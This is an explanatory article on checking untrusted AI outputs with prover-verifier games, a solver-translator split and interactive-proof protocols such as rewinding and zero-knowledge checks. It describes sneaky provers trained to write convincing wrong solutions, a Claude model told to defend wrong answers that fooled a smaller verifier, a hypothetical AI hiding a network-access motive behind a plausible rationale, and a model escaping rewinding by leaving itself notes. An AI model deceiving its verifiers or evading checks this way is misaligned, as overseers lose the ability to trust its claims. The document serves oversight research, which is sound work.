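Anil and colleagues prove that when the verifier commits to a strategy before receiving the claims, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound proof systems, provided the players can carry out such a system. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a valid proof system exists, but in equilibrium the players instead prioritise correct verdicts on the most probable inputs.

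A verifier can also do well in training for the wrong reason, such as recognising a pattern in the prover's messages that tends to accompany false claims. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and kept training the prover against it. In one task, the verifier could see only part of an image and had to identify the colour of a plus sign, with the prover suggesting where to look. The retrained prover never fooled this verifier, but it always fooled one that had trained with a fully cooperative prover.

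### A small verifier and a sneaky prover

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the game to language models. It used school maths problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

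Newer models show a weaker version of this pattern. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models and measured how well two small models could finish a problem when given part of a trace. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help the small models (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so strong models can still produce reasoning that weaker ones can use.

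Kirchner and colleagues' training repeats three steps:

1. Train a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting prover and from earlier rounds.
2. Train a fresh prover by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that gives it one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write convincing solutions that are wrong.
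3. Add the new prover's solutions to the next verifier's training data.

The verifier scores several solutions to each problem by how convincing they are. A solution that scores above average gets a reward equal to the difference if it fits the role, and a penalty of the same size if it doesn't. In the helpful role, for example, a correct solution 2 points above average gets 2, and a wrong one with the same score gets −2. Any solution that scores at or below average gets −1, even if it is correct, so training discourages some correct answers.

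An alternative reward that prioritised fitting the role worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions remained easy to tell apart by style, so the verifier could probably score well without checking the maths.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the prover could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

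To test whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and analysed 15,983 verdicts. The contractors were faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. They judged its final solutions as accurately as the starting model's, although the prover by then solved far more problems. An earlier pilot suggested that the sneaky solutions also became better at fooling people, but this evidence is weak because the pilot's ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired.

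The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the prover trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) give the final accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Some of this loss may be avoidable, since the prover had to work out its answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could write the explanation.

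### One model solves and another explains

Kim and Lee trained a *solver* for correctness and then left it unchanged. A *translator* rewrote its solutions in a form that a weaker verifier could check.

Let v(x, z) be the verifier's estimate of the probability that solution z to problem x is correct, where "correct" means only that the final answer is right. A prover π is *checkable* if some verifier meets two conditions:

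- Completeness: if π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: if any solution z is incorrect, whoever wrote it, then v(x, z) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues' definition also required the prover to be correct on every problem. Kim and Lee drop that requirement, so a prover can make mistakes and still count as checkable if the verifier rejects them.

A *faithful* translator always keeps the solver's final answer. In the *decoupled* game, one translator tries to be faithful and convincing, while a sneaky translator receives the right answer and writes a convincing solution that ends with a different one. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the players are in equilibrium exactly when the first translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

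The proof starts by noting that a perfect verifier would make no errors, so a verifier that chooses its strategy first will choose one that makes none. If it gave some wrong solution any probability of being correct, the sneaky translator would switch to that solution, and the verifier would make an error. Doubting a correct translation would also be an error. A translator that changed the solver's answer could get more reward by keeping it.

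This argument assumes that the available strategies include a perfect verifier. A small model may be unable to follow any such strategy, and a model that could might not need the explanations, since a verifier that already knew every answer would satisfy the theorem without reading them.

In the experiments, the solver and translators were Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee used 16,000 school maths problems for training and another 1,024 for testing:

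| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation reduced accuracy very little. This is less impressive given that the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The comparison with the ordinary game is also uneven, because the prover in that game couldn't reason before it began its explanation. Kim and Lee say this may be another main cause of its low score.

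As in the original experiment, the sneaky translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. The faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organised. The results show that a translator can preserve accuracy, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the faithful translator's solutions easier to check, so it's unclear how much checking a translator saves.

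### Does the translation show how the solver got its answer?

The decoupled game doesn't require the translation to reflect the solver's reasoning, because its definition of faithfulness compares only the final answers. For example, in one of Kim and Lee's samples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculated that the library lent 126 books today, added 42 and answered 168.

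After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator gave the figures 42 and 126 and then the answer 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gave the same two figures but answered 126. A reader has to do the addition to tell which solution is right. That is easy here, but in a harder problem the missing step could be the one the reader most needs.

A valid mathematical proof establishes its theorem even if the translation doesn't follow the solver's reasoning. That reasoning matters more when an overseer wants to know why an AI recommended something. If an AI chose a supplier in order to gain access to a company's network, a translator could still write a sensible case for that supplier based on price and delivery times.

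Separating the solver from the translator has one advantage for honesty. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's working to look good could encourage the model to hide its intentions. With a separate translator, the developer can leave the solver's working alone and inspect it when the stakes are high. The developer could also test the translator by changing one step in the working and checking whether the change appears in the translation. If the translator silently corrects the step, it is writing its own argument instead of translating the solver's.

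### Counting only the checks that pass

A clear explanation can still mislead the person deciding whether to accept an answer. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who questioned a single AI adviser became no more accurate. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a rule for such conversations under which the person can ask for explanations, but only passed checks count towards acceptance.

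Each check needs two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, whatever the AI says. Let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. If every botched check lets the claim through, a false claim passes with probability at most

u = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/u after each passed check. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. They reject it after any failed check, or if they run out of rounds.

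Suppose an AI multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and gives the result as C. The person can check this without repeating the whole multiplication by picking a random column r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2. If the person makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the score. Five passes bring it to 32, above the 20 needed for a 5% risk.

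The chance that a false claim passes all n checks is the chance that it passes the first, times the chance that it passes the second given that it passed the first, and so on. If each of these chances is at most u, the product is at most uⁿ, even if the checks aren't independent. Zhang and colleagues' theorem therefore requires the limit u to hold after every possible conversation.

A limit that holds only on average gives much less protection. Suppose each check passes a false claim half the time overall, but 10% of false claims exploit a blind spot that makes every check pass. The other 90% then pass each check about 44% of the time:

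| Number of checks | Limit holds after every conversation | 10% of false claims exploit a blind spot | All checks share one source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 11.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10.0% | 50% |

In the last column, the checks always pass or fail together, for example because they all rely on the same faulty record. Checks after the first then add no evidence.

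The AI can also steer the conversation towards questions where it is hard to catch. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues reserve a fixed share of the rounds for random checks and let the person follow up on suspicions in the rest. If each round of the matrix review has a 50% chance of being a random check, and the other questions catch nothing, q rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the person needs 11 passes instead of 5.

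A review can be too long as well as too short, because each extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail if the AI answers badly or the person makes a mistake. If there is a 98% chance in each round that both do their part, a true claim passes all five rounds of a five-round review at least 90% of the time, but the guarantee for 20 rounds is only 67%.

As with Claim A, random checks rarely find a lone error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements and may break just one. If the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, 332 random checks must all pass to keep the risk of accepting a schedule with one broken requirement to 5%. Checking the whole list twice would take 200 checks and, if the organiser's mistakes are independent, would miss the broken requirement only 1% of the time.

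No people have tried the protocol yet. Zhang and colleagues report conversations between two language models, where the verifier could accept an answer without running this kind of check. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, it fooled the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6.1% of runs. The rate rose to 9.1% when the instructions described the verifier as a smaller model and asked for a convincing defence throughout.

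The same pair did worse on harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, this time without instructions to deceive. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged, compared with 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and may have challenged only the parts it partly understood.

### Answers with no short convincing form

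Training can teach a maker to present evidence clearly, but some claims have no evidence that a weak checker can use. Anil and colleagues' single-message game is closely related to the class *NP*, the set of questions where every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check. A single input can prove that a program has a bug, but there may be no short proof that it has none. Without one, a sound verifier has to reject the claim or do most of the checking itself, however well the prover writes. Longer exchanges can cover more questions, and some proof systems remain sound against any prover.

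The other danger is that the prover learns to persuade the verifier used in training. Kirchner and colleagues tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, without assigning roles. The verifiers generally became harder to exploit over the rounds, but people did not judge the solutions significantly more accurately. This result and the one on sneaky solutions come from the same flawed pilot.

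The sneaky role helps by turning persuasive mistakes into training data, but it exposes only the tricks that the prover finds. The developer also needs an answer key to know which solutions are wrong. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write checkable answers in subjects where the answers aren't known, but they tested only school maths. Before relying on such a model for research reports, a developer would need experts to check some of its reports in full, including ones that the training verifier scored highly.

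## Can one untrusted AI be checked without an opponent?

A verifier that has learned to resist one prover may still be fooled by another. *Interactive proofs*, which cryptographers have studied since the 1980s, remove this danger for the questions they cover. A prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier, and soundness has to hold against every possible prover, meaning that a false claim has only a small probability of passing, whatever the prover says. That probability depends on the verifier's own random choices. The guarantee therefore holds whether an AI makes a false claim through carelessness, reward hacking or a hidden goal, and the verifier doesn't need an honest opponent, as it would in a debate.

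Training then affects only completeness. Zhang and colleagues point out that soundness has to hold against every prover, while researchers measure a trained model's ability to convince the verifier over a range of typical questions. A badly trained model would fail to prove some true claims, but it would be no better at proving false ones. The penalties can also be mild, because if at most a third of false claims pass, the deterrence condition requires a loss of only half the gain from a successful lie.

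The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the right answer to any question in PSPACE. Debate covers the same class but needs two provers. The single-prover method fails, however, when the answer depends on human judgment.

### Questions that no expert can answer

A small example shows how the method works and why it fails. Suppose a company has two records, numbered 0 and 1, with payments of 5 and 9 dollars. The line 5 + 4x passes through both payments. If an AI claims that the second payment is 10 dollars, its line is 5 + 5x. The two lines meet only at x = 0, so a question about almost any x reveals the error. At x = 738, the true value is 2,957 and the AI's is 3,695.

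The same idea works for 1,024 payments. A polynomial of degree at most 1,023 passes through all of them, and two different such polynomials agree at no more than 1,023 values of x. If the AI commits to a polynomial and the verifier then picks x at random from a trillion values (using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number), the verifier could ask a single question and miss a lie about one record at most about once in a billion times. Checking claim A, the exact total of the payments, would then take one question instead of about a thousand.

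The company has no record 738, and only somebody who had gone through every record could calculate a value for it. If the value depends on human judgment, the question doesn't make sense, because nobody can say what an expert would think of a contract partway between two real ones.

The theory again treats the expert as an oracle. A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold no matter which oracle the computation consults. Debate relativizes, but the proof of IP = PSPACE does not. Guan and colleagues quote the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

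Some oracles can answer these in-between questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) presents a protocol for oracles that behave like low-degree polynomials. The verifier asks the oracle only one question. Any database can be extended to such an oracle, but someone the verifier trusts would have to calculate the extra values. Chen, Kalai and Xi see it as a first step towards a protocol for any oracle that a simple machine learning model could learn.

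### Why the prover can hide one wrong answer

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle giving random answers. For computations of t steps, no protocol works in general if the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle grows more slowly than t. This is true even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages, and even if the protocol only has to withstand cheaters with limited computing power.

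The proof uses two oracles that differ in one random place. In Claim A, suppose record 700 shows 2,000 dollars. To prove a total that is 300 dollars too high, the AI can behave exactly as an honest AI would at a company with the same records, except that record 700 shows 2,300 dollars. A complete check must accept the honest AI's proof, so the verifier can detect the false total only by reading record 700. The AI's messages don't point to that record, because at the imagined company it is an ordinary one. A verifier that reads 44 records will find it about 4% of the time. In a debate, an opponent who knew the records would point it out.

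### Answers that survive a few mistakes

Chen and colleagues avoid this barrier by covering only robust computations. They call a computation *ε-robust* if it tolerates errors in up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. Claim B, that most records comply with the law, tolerates 102 wrong entries out of 1,024, so its ε is about a tenth. An AI must give wrong answers to more than a fraction ε of the questions to prove a false result, so a number of random checks proportional to 1/ε will probably find a wrong answer. Random checks offer no such protection for Claim A, because a single wrong entry can change its total.

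Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer of several people. This protects against occasional human mistakes, but it doesn't help with Claim A. If three people read each record, the computation involves 3,072 questions, and two wrong answers about the same record are enough to change the total. That is 0.07% of the answers, compared with 0.1% when one person reads each record, so the lie becomes harder to find. Redundancy would help only if each record affected many of the questions. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn their suggestion into a theory.

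Robustness is also harder to achieve when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the expert's first answer decides which of two subsidiaries to investigate, and the other 1,023 questions are about that subsidiary. If only the first answer is false, just one answer in 1,024 is wrong, but all the other questions are about the wrong subsidiary. The investigation is robust only if both subsidiaries would lead to the same verdict.

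### Rewinding the model

Spot checks on a list catch false entries, but the verifier still has to work out the result from the list. For Claim B, this only means counting to 1,024. In a larger task, the expert's answers might feed into billions of further steps, and the AI could lie about any of them.

Guan and colleagues designed a protocol that checks both the answers and the calculation:

1. The AI runs the computation and records every answer from the oracle, along with the result of every other step.
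2. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code. Two records that differ anywhere have encodings that differ in a substantial share of positions, so the verifier can detect a false record by looking at a few of them.
3. The AI proves that its final output follows from the recorded answers. With the answers already filled in, this is an ordinary calculation without human judgment, so standard proof methods work.
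4. The verifier picks some of the oracle questions at random, recovers each question and its recorded answer from the encoding, and puts the question to the real oracle. A single mismatch leads to rejection.

The theorem uses about 1.8/ε questions, or 18 for Claim B, and a false result passes at most a third of the time. Five runs, 90 questions in total, reduce this limit to 0.4%.

The encoded record is at least as long as the computation, so the AI doesn't send it. Instead, the verifier asks for the few positions it needs. A dishonest AI that remembers the earlier questions can invent each new answer to fit its previous ones, without having a complete record.

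The verifier prevents this by *rewinding* the model. It saves the model's state as soon as the model has fixed its record, and restores that state before each question. No answer can depend on the verifier's other questions, so the saved state already determines the model's answer to every possible question. This has the same effect as making the model write out the whole record in advance.

Cryptographers can get a similar effect with two provers that cannot communicate, by asking the second one of the questions the first has already answered, chosen at random. Unlike rewinding, this divides the chance of catching a false claim by the number of questions. With 100 questions, a chance of two in three would fall to one in 150.

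### What the checks cost

In the table, the computation has n bits of input and m bits of output. It takes S steps in total, and its longest chain of dependent steps has length D. It makes ℓ queries to the oracle, in d rounds that each depend on earlier answers. The table omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Protocol | Sound against | Verifier's questions to the oracle | Verifier's other work | Honest prover's work |
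|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | Any prover | d/ε | d · (εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Polynomial in S |
| Chen and colleagues, with cryptography | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Polynomial in S |
| Guan and colleagues | Any prover that the verifier can rewind | 1/ε | n + m + 1/ε, after preprocessing | n + m + S + 1/ε |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Any prover that faces an honest opponent | A number that doesn't grow with S | log S | S · log S |

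In Chen and colleagues' protocol without cryptography, the verifier avoids nearly all the human judgments but still does a lot of computing because of the term εℓD. If one round contains a million questions, with ε = 0.1 and D = 100, the term is 10 million.

Their cryptographic protocol avoids that work. The prover sends a short fingerprint of its record and is assumed to lack the computing power to change the record afterwards without changing the fingerprint. Guan and colleagues are wary of such assumptions while AI is bringing them under increasing scrutiny. Rewinding works even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

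Debate also needs few human judgments and works for some computations that aren't ε-robust for any useful ε. But it needs an honest opponent that can find the flaw.

### Tests with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier receives only six nonzero pixels and identifies the digit correctly for 59.4% of random selections. Each computation ran the classifier on many random selections from one image and reported whether a majority of the outputs were a particular digit. The typical ε was about 0.3, and the probability of a false result passing was less than one in a trillion.

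The table gives medians, with times as multiples of the time taken to run the computation directly:

| Oracle questions in the computation | Verifier's oracle questions | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 67 million (2^26) | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of questions the verifier asked hardly changed because it depends on ε, not on the size of the computation. Checking became faster than running the computation directly at about seven million questions.

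That threshold would be much lower for a slower oracle. Guan and colleagues had calculated the classifier's answers in advance, so looking one up took less than a billionth of a second. If an expert charged 1 dollar per answer, the largest check would cost 80 dollars in fees instead of 67 million.

In a separate test without an oracle, the rewound prover was between 1.8 and 2.1 times as fast as Flock, a recent cryptographic proof system, on a standard hashing task. The rewound prover didn't need cryptographic fingerprints, and it could leave parts of the encoding unfinished until the verifier asked for them. It also ran at a lower security level. A cheater in Flock's setting can retry in private any number of times, while a rewound prover gets one attempt per run, which the verifier sees.

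The digit experiment doesn't show that the protocol is useful for oversight. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many answers itself, without a prover. They also chose 50 images for which the smallest computation had an ε of at least 1/8. The protocol is meant for computations that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, and the computations in this experiment did neither.

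### What the guarantee requires

The verifier needs a complete description of the computation. In general, it also has to read that description once in advance, which takes about as long as running the computation. This *preprocessing* is worthwhile if the verifier then checks the same procedure on thousands of inputs, but not if every claim needs a new procedure. The digit computations avoided preprocessing only because they consisted of identical blocks.

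For many tasks, nobody can write such a description. A company can specify how to review its records, but no one has a step-by-step procedure for judging whether a research plan is good. Chen and colleagues say that tasks people don't know how to do are an open problem.

Rewinding also fails if the model can store anything outside the state that the verifier restores. An AI agent that can write to a file, send a message or use a website could leave itself a note about the earlier questions. A clock could also reveal that time had passed. The developer would therefore have to run the model in a sealed environment during the check. Guan and colleagues don't count the work of saving and restoring the model, but each restoration of a real model means copying its state.

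The theory also treats the oracle's answers as fixed and correct. If an expert agreed with an honest AI's recorded answers 99% of the time, a true claim would still fail a 76-question check more than half the time. At 77% agreement, which is the estimate for safety researchers on the clearer pairs of research proposals, a true claim would pass an 18-question check less than 1% of the time. The verifier could tolerate some mismatches, but it would then have to ask more questions to tell lies from ordinary disagreement.

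Asking people more questions doesn't help if they consistently make the same mistake. In a post about such errors, Irving explains that the theory of debate starts from an expensive procedure that would give a safe answer if people carried it out in full. Single-prover protocols make the same assumption. They can prove that an answer follows from what the experts would say, but not that the experts are right.

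### Checking an answer without seeing the data

Sometimes the verifier isn't allowed to see the evidence. An employer may need to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, but has no right to see their medical records. A drug company may want proof that an AI-designed molecule passes certain tests before the molecule's owner reveals the structure. A *zero-knowledge* proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

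Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that this is impossible for some computations that use an oracle, even if the verifier can run at least as long as the original computation. They also rule out a weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn part of the secret but not enough to reconstruct it.

To see why, suppose there are 2^100 possible molecules and 100 laboratory tests, and each molecule passes each test with probability one half. On average, one molecule passes them all, but there is a 37% chance that none does. Nobody could find a successful molecule by trying them one at a time. The AI claims to know one, and the secret is its structure.

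A dishonest AI can pick any molecule, pretend that it passed every test, and otherwise behave as an honest AI would. As with record 700, the verifier can catch this only by checking the right item, here by testing that molecule. To order the test, the verifier has to know the molecule's structure. A verifier that reliably rejects false claims must therefore also learn the structure when the claim is true.

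A second AI doesn't solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only one knows it, the opponent and the judge together are in the same position as a single verifier. Robustness doesn't guarantee privacy either, because even one spot check can reveal a whole molecule.

Chiesa and colleagues show that privacy becomes possible if the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The laboratory signs each result together with the question it answers. The AI then proves in zero knowledge that it has a complete record of the computation in which every signature is valid. The verifier never contacts the laboratory and learns nothing about the molecule beyond the claim. The method requires secure hash functions and a laboratory that signs only genuine results and keeps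 its key secret.

This method doesn't require the computation to be robust, so it could also prove Claim A, but it wouldn't save any expert work. The AI needs a signed answer to every question in the computation, so the expert would have to read and sign all 1,024 records, which would cost 1,024 dollars. Signed answers are more promising when the oracle is a database or another AI model, because trusted hardware can then produce and sign the answers automatically.
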